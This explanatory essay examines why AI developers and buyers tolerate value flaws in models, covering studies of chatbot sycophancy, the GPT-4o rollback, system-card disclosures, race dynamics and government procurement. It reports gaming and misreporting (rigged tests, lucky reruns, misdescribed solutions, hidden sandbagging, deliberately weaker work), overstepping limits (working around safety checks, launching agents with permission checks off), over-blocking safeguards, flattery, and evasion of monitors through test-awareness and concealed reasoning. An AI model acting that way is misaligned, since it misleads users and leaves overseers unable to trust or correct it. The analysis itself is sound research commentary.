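Cheng and colleagues tested whether 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed things users had done or planned to do. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. The researchers gave the models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. Across three sets of prompts, the models endorsed the user's actions on average 49% more often than people did.

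The clearest evidence came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Reddit users have their own biases, but the result held up when the researchers replaced the forum's judgments with those of paid crowdworkers.

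The models endorsed harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, in 47% of the answers that gave a clear verdict. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 actions, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the actions, which is still a lot.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels where the Reddit forum had blamed them but GPT-4o had taken their side, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own in eight rounds of live chat. Half talked to a flattering chatbot, which endorsed people about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and half to a critical one.

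All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference in ratings between the flattering and critical versions.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
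| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel, discussed in live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because participants already had firm opinions about them. Even so, a single conversation raised participants' ratings of how right they felt from about 4.2 to 5.2. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the flattering condition. This may be partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

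Participants rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they said they were 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot. Flattery, a flaw in the chatbot's values, also made people think better of those values. They trusted its integrity 6 to 9% more, and many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

In the second experiment, participants rated a reply as less trustworthy and lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. The general distrust of AI that pollsters measure may therefore do little to reduce the harm from flattery.

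### What one conversation can't show

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so part of the difference may be because criticism made people more contrite. A neutral chatbot would have helped separate the two effects, but Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval, which made one hard to design.

Each participant also used only one version of the chatbot, so although those who used the flattering version rated it higher than others rated the critical one, nobody chose between the two. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) partly fill this gap in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In their experiments on political topics, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them and chose to talk to those chatbots. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones biased.

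Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions shortly after a single session, so their experiments can't show whether people would come back, how they would feel about the flattery after a month, or whether anyone's relationships suffered. Some people might grow tired of the flattery or notice that the chatbot agrees with everything. Others might come to rely on it and stop asking friends who would tell them they were wrong.

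Longer studies have looked at dependence more than flattery. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but not how much the chatbot flattered them.

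Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't reduce the harm from flattery, because it attracts users and developers have little incentive to remove it. They suggest that regulators could require tests for flattery before release. Their results support this view as long as users don't recognise the flattery. Users may behave differently when they recognise it, as millions had the chance to do with GPT-4o.

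### The rise and fall of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had updated its personality several times by the following spring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how another update made the model too flattering. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

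Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. The results of its automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

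The update reached ChatGPT's users on April 24 and 25, 2025. They soon posted examples of the model's absurd praise, including a reply congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was also fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. On April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

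People had clearly noticed this flattery, and many disliked it. But OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o so quickly that nobody could learn whether those users would have left. The earlier version also flattered users. Cheng and colleagues easily found quarrels in which GPT-4o sided with someone whom a crowd had blamed.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less flattering, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a companion or a creative partner, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) said these customers wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

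Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had validated his most harmful thoughts and drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. In November, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. By then California had passed a law on companion chatbots.

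OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to software developers. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure doesn't clearly show that few people still wanted the flawed product. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people. Most users also couldn't choose the model unless they paid. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

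The other users may have left for reasons other than the flattery. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and newer models were more capable. OpenAI also said it had used the protesters' feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic those models were. People who missed GPT-4o's manner could therefore get some of it from a more capable model.

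### Flattery people notice and flattery they like

The users who tested the April update liked it, yet many people disliked it within days of its release. One reason may be that flattery is hard to recognize from a single conversation. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant can believe it, but they will have doubts after seeing screenshots on social media of strangers receiving the same praise for ridiculous plans.

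Exaggeration also makes flattery easier to recognise. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery increased people's trust in the chatbot's integrity when its tone was neutral, but hardly did so when its tone was warm and humanlike. The difference was only just statistically significant, but Yuan Sun and Ting Wang (2025) found something similar in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. Agreeing with users made an already friendly chatbot seem less genuine and reduced their trust in it, but increased their trust in a less friendly one.

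The people who liked the flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought they had received fair advice, so they weren't knowingly tolerating a flaw. The customers who demanded GPT-4o's return in August 2025 are a better example of tolerance, because the April episode had made its flattery widely known. Even they may have wanted its warmth rather than its false agreement. A developer can provide warmth without false agreement, since a chatbot can be kind while telling someone to apologise. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warmer tone made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

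Customers will therefore probably push developers to remove embarrassing flattery, as they did in April 2025, but not subtler flattery. A developer that relies on complaints and ratings may stop reducing flattery once the praise no longer sounds ridiculous. Its chatbot could still be telling users who were in the wrong that they were right, and those users would rate it highly for doing so.

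## Why do developers release models with flaws they know about?

Developers find flaws by testing each model before release. They describe many of these flaws in a system card, a document that also covers the model's tests and risks. They release the model anyway, usually on the grounds that the flaws are rare, that earlier models were no better, or that safeguards will catch the worst results.

### What developers report

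Anthropic sells its most capable Claude model as Fable, for general use with extra safeguards against requests about hacking or biological weapons, and as Mythos, for vetted users only with looser safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which came out on September 1, lists several value flaws. While monitoring use inside the company, Anthropic caught the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

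Anthropic defends the workarounds on the grounds that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. The company found no open malice, long-term deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in its monitoring. This difference matters because an agent with its own aims would be far more dangerous. But an agent that breaks rules to finish a job still has a value flaw, and we should expect that flaw from training that rewards finished jobs. Low rates of misbehaviour can also add up. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 outputs and produced ten million outputs a day would misbehave 1,000 times a day.

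Version 5.2 followed ten weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as better at coding, reasoning and vision. It is also better at noticing tests. Anthropic's investigators read the model's internal states during simulated conversations and scored how far it treated each one as a test. In 43% of them, the suspicion shaped a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) cites these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much better the model behaves in tests than in use.

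OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, are similarly mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The newsletter Transformer quotes the company as saying that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use in which Astra operates tools, at considerable expense.

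OpenAI detected less misbehaviour in Astra, but this is less reassuring because it also found that the model had become better at avoiding detection. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, said the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Developers also defend a new model by comparing it with an old one. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 while acknowledging that it was less aligned than the company's larger models. Sonnet 5 was still better than its predecessor on most measures. These comparisons show whether models are improving, but a buyer needs a fixed standard to judge whether either model is good enough.

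### What can block a launch

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training. It uses automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and outside experts who try to provoke bad behaviour. It then compares the results with thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Developers usually release a model even if it crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the model with filters that block requests for such help, and judges the remaining risk to be low but not negligible. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the "High" level in any of three areas: biological and chemical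 weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

Ordinary value flaws are mostly outside this system. Anthropic assesses misalignment, but its risk thresholds are based on whether misalignment could lead to a catastrophe. A model could flatter every user without coming near those thresholds. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release, but it didn't say how much flattery would be enough to block one.

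The company that develops a model decides whether to release it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided. Outside testers advise both companies but have no veto.

Developers have to use judgement when they apply thresholds. In one test, Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training against harmful requests run simulated political influence campaigns. It scored 29.5 out of 32 at discouraging people from voting and 28.5 at inflaming social divisions. Both scores were in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the scores were close to the maximum, and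 it noted that the finished model refused the task. Those are fair points, but a test can't block a release if even its worst result is inconclusive.

A second threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. In early November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic still decided that version 5.2 didn't cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision and argues that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though most turn out well. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

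### How much risk is too much?

Few developers say how much risk they are willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. By contrast, Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives a number for the highest risk of death it thinks the public should have to tolerate.

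The policies also didn't make clear who had the final decision on stopping a release, and most companies said they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to the difficulty of the science.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had proposed the standard they used. A number would also be hard to defend, because nobody knows how to estimate the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. But without a number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has lowered its standards.

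Anthropic released its version 5.1 model even as it raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

The fullest defence of releasing a model with known flaws is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. It thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. It also expects its safeguards to prevent most catastrophes that the known flaws might otherwise cause.

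METR published a review of this argument on October 20, 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the idea that training had made the models trustworthy. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

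If the risk is low because models have limited ability, that conclusion will stop holding as they improve. There are already signs of this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection, but still judged the model's covert abilities too weak to change its assessment. METR's review came out seven weeks after the model went on sale and less than three weeks before its successor's release.

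### How a race reduces caution

Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. Slower testing might have revealed more, but it would have given competitors time to get ahead. An earlier example showed how a firm might deploy a risky system because a rival would do so anyway, but it took the level of risk as given. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up for speed.

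"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and the chance that it avoids disaster is $s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

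Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. It will therefore accept defeat as long as

$$(1 - e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

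The leader chooses the highest safety level, up to 1, that satisfies this condition. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that level is only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%.

In another case, neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding a little safety lowers a team's chance of winning and helps the team only if it wins, which happens half the time. These effects balance when both teams choose $s = 1/(2e)$, again capped at 1.

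| Enmity ($e$) | Risk if neither team knows any capabilities | Risk if both know the leader is ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

Knowing rivals' positions can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. More competitors also raise the risk. When teams know nothing and have full enmity, going from two teams to three raises it from 50% to 67%. The risk falls when ability varies more between teams, since cutting corners then seldom changes who wins.

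The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model has a single winner, whereas several AI companies sell competing products at the same time, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. But in this model, good intentions can lead a developer to take more risk, because one that considers itself much more responsible than its rivals will dread their success.

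In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that competition needn't reduce safety if unsafe products cost their makers enough. Customers can impose that cost by refusing to buy them, courts by awarding damages, and regulators by setting minimum standards.

Customers and courts can't punish a developer if a flaw stays hidden or the developer can't afford the damages. Regulators need to keep up with the technology, and most of the expertise they need is inside the companies. Customers can easily punish the maker of a coding agent that obviously cheats. But if a model recognises when it is being tested, customers, courts and regulators may all fail to punish its maker, because nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can observe the flaw.

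Askell and colleagues say that when these institutions fail, developers face a collective action problem, much like the clients choosing a cheap AI lawyer. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, share both the gains from cooperating and the losses from a disaster, and lose little if they keep an agreement that another company breaks.

### Exceptions for rivals

Several developers' safety policies address the possibility that competitors will release systems with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards stronger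 than the other developer's.

Anthropic's policy used to include a similar exception. The company promised to pause if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough, but said it might lower its requirements if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. *Time* magazine reported that under the new policy Anthropic will delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) says the company's adoption of its own protocols depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

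A reasonable argument for these exceptions is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the public still faces the danger, and the careful developer loses influence over customers, researchers and governments. In the race model, a leader that promised perfect safety whatever its rivals did would often lose to one that made no such promise.

But exceptions like these make a careful company's standards depend on those of a careless competitor. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards across the industry could weaken when several developers measure risk against their competitors. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits how far its standards can fall, but they could still drop to just above the least careful developer's.

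### Flaws that customers complain about

Developers keep working on flaws that bother customers, which is the best evidence against a general race to the bottom. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed in the system card that the model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the exact values a test expected, or by changing the test, instead of writing a general solution. Anthropic had only partial fixes at the time. Three months later, it released the Claude 4 models and said they were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

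Progress has continued, but the problem has also changed form. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and Mythos Preview on 37.5%. When told not to cheat, they did so on 37.5% and 20% respectively. Mythos Preview also cheated in ways that earlier models hadn't. When its score depended on measured performance, it ran the same code repeatedly to get a lucky result, and wrote in its notes, "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low".

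*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) presents tentative results, from a few days' work, which suggest that part of Fable 5.2's improvement is in avoiding the kinds of cheating that are easiest to recognise. On a set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on one task where it did cheat, adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions so well that they looked honest on a first reading.

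Developers may be unintentionally training models to conceal cheating. If they penalise the cheating they detect, they reward models for hiding it better as well as for being honest. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models become more capable, and that it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove the training tasks that encourage such behaviour.

Developers work to reduce cheating partly because it hurts paying customers. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with people who wanted to misuse it, which mostly harms people other than the customer. This difference is what one would expect if customers' complaints influence which flaws a developer fixes first, though one pair of models can't establish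 a trend, and Anthropic does train its models to refuse harmful requests.

Customers can also force a developer to reverse a deliberate decision. Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective at some AI research because it was concerned that AI was developing too quickly. It disclosed the practice in the system card but chose not to show users when it was happening. From Anthropic's point of view the model was doing what it should, but it was secretly giving worse work to researchers who had paid for its best. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) recounts that Anthropic abandoned the hidden restrictions after researchers protested. For version 5.2, the company announced that it had held back the model's skills in some areas of AI research. Even so, some users now accuse Claude of silently sabotaging their projects, and Breunig traces much of the distrust to the earlier secrecy.

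Excessive caution brings complaints too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update that made Fable 5's biology safeguards block substantially fewer harmless requests. Commercial pressure therefore makes safeguards more precise, but it also gives developers a reason to loosen them.

### Holding a model back, or releasing it to learn

Developers do sometimes delay or restrict a release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that people could download and run themselves, saying that it needed more safety tests and couldn't take the model back once it was released. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a handful of organisations access, because it considered the model too disruptive for general release with any existing safeguards. Less than three months later, it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with new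 safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

These decisions show that developers sometimes resist commercial pressure. But the main concern with Mythos Preview was that people might misuse its strong hacking ability, and filters can block many hacking requests. Filters are less useful against a value flaw, which can appear in the middle of an ordinary task. Anthropic did respond directly to bad dispositions around the end of August 2026, when it paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models. It released Fable 5.1 at about the same time.

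Releasing a flawed model can also be the best way to find its flaws. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 outputs, a test of 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Developers would need to test about 30,000 outputs, in the right situations, to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Users try far more situations than any laboratory does. They noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it, and Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

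Releasing a flawed model to learn from its use works best when the harm is visible, small and easy to reverse, and when the developer watches for it. A programmer who finds that a model has rigged a test can report it, and the company can correct the next version. The case for release is much weaker when a model behaves well whenever it detects signs that it is being checked. Users may report nothing for months, and the developer may take the lack of reports as evidence that the release was safe.

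## Do organisations that buy AI insist on sound values?

Companies and government departments have more power over AI developers than individual users do. They can test a model before buying it, write conditions into the contract and take a large order elsewhere. They use this power mainly to protect themselves, and those that do object to a model's values disagree about what counts as a flaw.

### What business buyers look for

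The Futurum Group, a research company, asked 876 decision-makers how they choose AI vendors. The top three criteria were expertise in AI (52%), data handling and privacy controls (51%), and price (45%). Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), which covered 306 senior technology executives, found that organisations prioritised security and how well AI fits with their other systems. Gartner's *AI Adoption in Software Market* (2026) classes 69% of software buyers as "balanced adopters", who want innovation but also reliability.

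A buyer with these priorities would reject a system for some value flaws. A coding agent that rigs its tests is unreliable, and one that works around its permissions is a security risk. But a chatbot that flatters a company's customers could be secure, cheap and dependable. If the company judges chatbots by customer ratings, the flattery may even help the vendor win the contract.

Many buyers also consider few alternatives. In HG Insights' *2026 B2B Buying Disconnect Report* (2026), 83% of buyers shortlisted three products or fewer, and 79% had already heard of the product they bought when they started their research. Reviews influenced 74% of buyers, while only 13% used analysts' reports. Reviewers can warn that a tool is slow or inaccurate, but they are no better placed than other users to notice subtle flattery or well-hidden cheating. Buyers may be getting more careful. *Enterprise AI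 buyers increase spending but demand proof* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 450 technology buyers in four countries who were spending more on AI and scrutinising their purchases more closely.

### Many companies suffer harm and keep using AI

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to the consultancy's survey said their organisations regularly used AI. A trade-press summary, IDM's *McKinsey*, reports that 51% had experienced at least one negative consequence. Inaccuracy was the most common, at 30%, followed by cybersecurity problems at 10% and trouble complying with regulations at 8%.

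These categories don't separate value flaws from ordinary errors. The figures also depend on what companies notice, which usually includes a security breach but may not include a chatbot encouraging a customer's bad decision.

McKinsey put the question only to organisations that were using AI, so its figure excludes any that had abandoned AI altogether. Those that had suffered harm were still using AI, though some may have changed products. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17% a year earlier. The main obstacles were cost, data privacy and security. Because those projects never went into use, this figure doesn't measure how many companies stop using a product after it causes harm.

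Few organisations that buy AI are likely to insist on sound values. HG Insights found that 75% of buyers of AI tools thought their purchase had lived up to expectations. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. A company that has benefited from AI will usually supervise a faulty product more closely, or replace it with another AI product, before it gives up AI altogether.

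### Grok and the defence contract

Government purchases are better evidence than surveys, because letters, leaks and court records sometimes show what officials knew about a model when they bought it.

On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of antisemitic messages on the social network X. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts, apologised and said it had corrected the instructions that led to them, according to The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Awards $200M AI Contract to Musk's xAI*. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for defence work. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not guarantee that amount.

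Contracts like these usually take much longer than six days to arrange, so officials had probably made most of the decision before the posts appeared. The short gap therefore doesn't mean that the posts had anything to do with the award. It isn't clear when officials chose xAI. A former Pentagon contracting official said the company's contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Still, the posts weren't enough to make the Pentagon postpone the announcement.

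The posts might not have come from a lasting flaw. If a bad instruction caused them, as xAI said, removing it could have solved the problem. What officials learned about Grok over the following months is therefore more revealing than the posts.

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes several internal warnings. The National Security Agency found in November 2024 that Grok had security problems that other models didn't. A later report circulated at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, found that Grok's failures without extra safeguards reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance". Futurism recounts that GSA officials also considered Grok too sycophantic. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI, whose team had sent its own warnings to superiors, resigned partly because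 he thought safety had become an afterthought.

Even so, the Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to allow Grok in classified systems, a month after an outcry over sexualised images it had made of real people. Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking whether the department had tested Grok as it normally tests what it buys. The Pentagon later added Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, more than a year after the original contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use*.

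This is tolerance in the full sense, because the government extended Grok's use after its own reviewers had identified the flaws, including sycophancy. But The Wall Street Journal reported that officials also found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games, where a willingness to say almost anything may be an advantage.

The GSA hesitated more than the Pentagon. It was about to offer Grok to civilian agencies when the July posts appeared. Its leaders kept pressing for the deal the following week, but told staff to remove Grok just before the planned announcement. The official reason is unclear, but according to Futurism, two employees told Wired that they blamed the posts. On September 25, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per organisation. If the posts did end the first deal, they delayed the offer by about eleven weeks at most.

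Agencies may not learn about each other's bad experiences with AI. Officials at four agencies, including the GSA and the Pentagon, told GAO, the government's audit office, that they weren't ready to share lessons from AI purchases because their policies didn't require them to collect any.

### The order against "woke" AI

On July 23, 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its contracts, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, and the order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. One of its examples of bias is an image generator that changed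 the race or sex of historical figures such as America's founders.

The order is unusual because it makes a model's values a condition of sale. It has some force because contracts must let the government charge a vendor for the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules. But guidance from the White House budget office that December lets agencies rely heavily on documents from the developer, such as system cards and usage policies. An agency could collect all of these without measuring how the model behaves.

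Taken literally, the truth-seeking principle would count against any sycophantic model, because a model that gives up a correct answer when the user objects isn't being truthful. The neutrality principle would seem to count against one that praises Hitler. According to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, more than 30 civic groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, but Grok remained on sale. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, which might cover some of the Pentagon's uses but not those of civilian agencies.

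Buyers will also disagree about what neutrality requires. One might object to a model that brings up racial discrimination unprompted, and another to a model trained to avoid the subject. A developer can satisfy both by letting each customer adjust the model's answers, but then the model's values depend on the customer's values.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon objected most seriously to a supplier that wanted to limit what its model could do. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that came to allow many military uses but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions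 but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but gave the company three days to accept his terms. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Within days, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

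This dispute was about a contract, but also about the model's values. Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The appeals judges later wrote that the company's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation, in an order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But the Pentagon also feared what Anthropic might train into future versions. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that fear as reasonable and upheld a designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

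Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority didn't accuse Anthropic of bad motives. On its reading, a disposition that the developer considers a safeguard can be a security risk to the buyer. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

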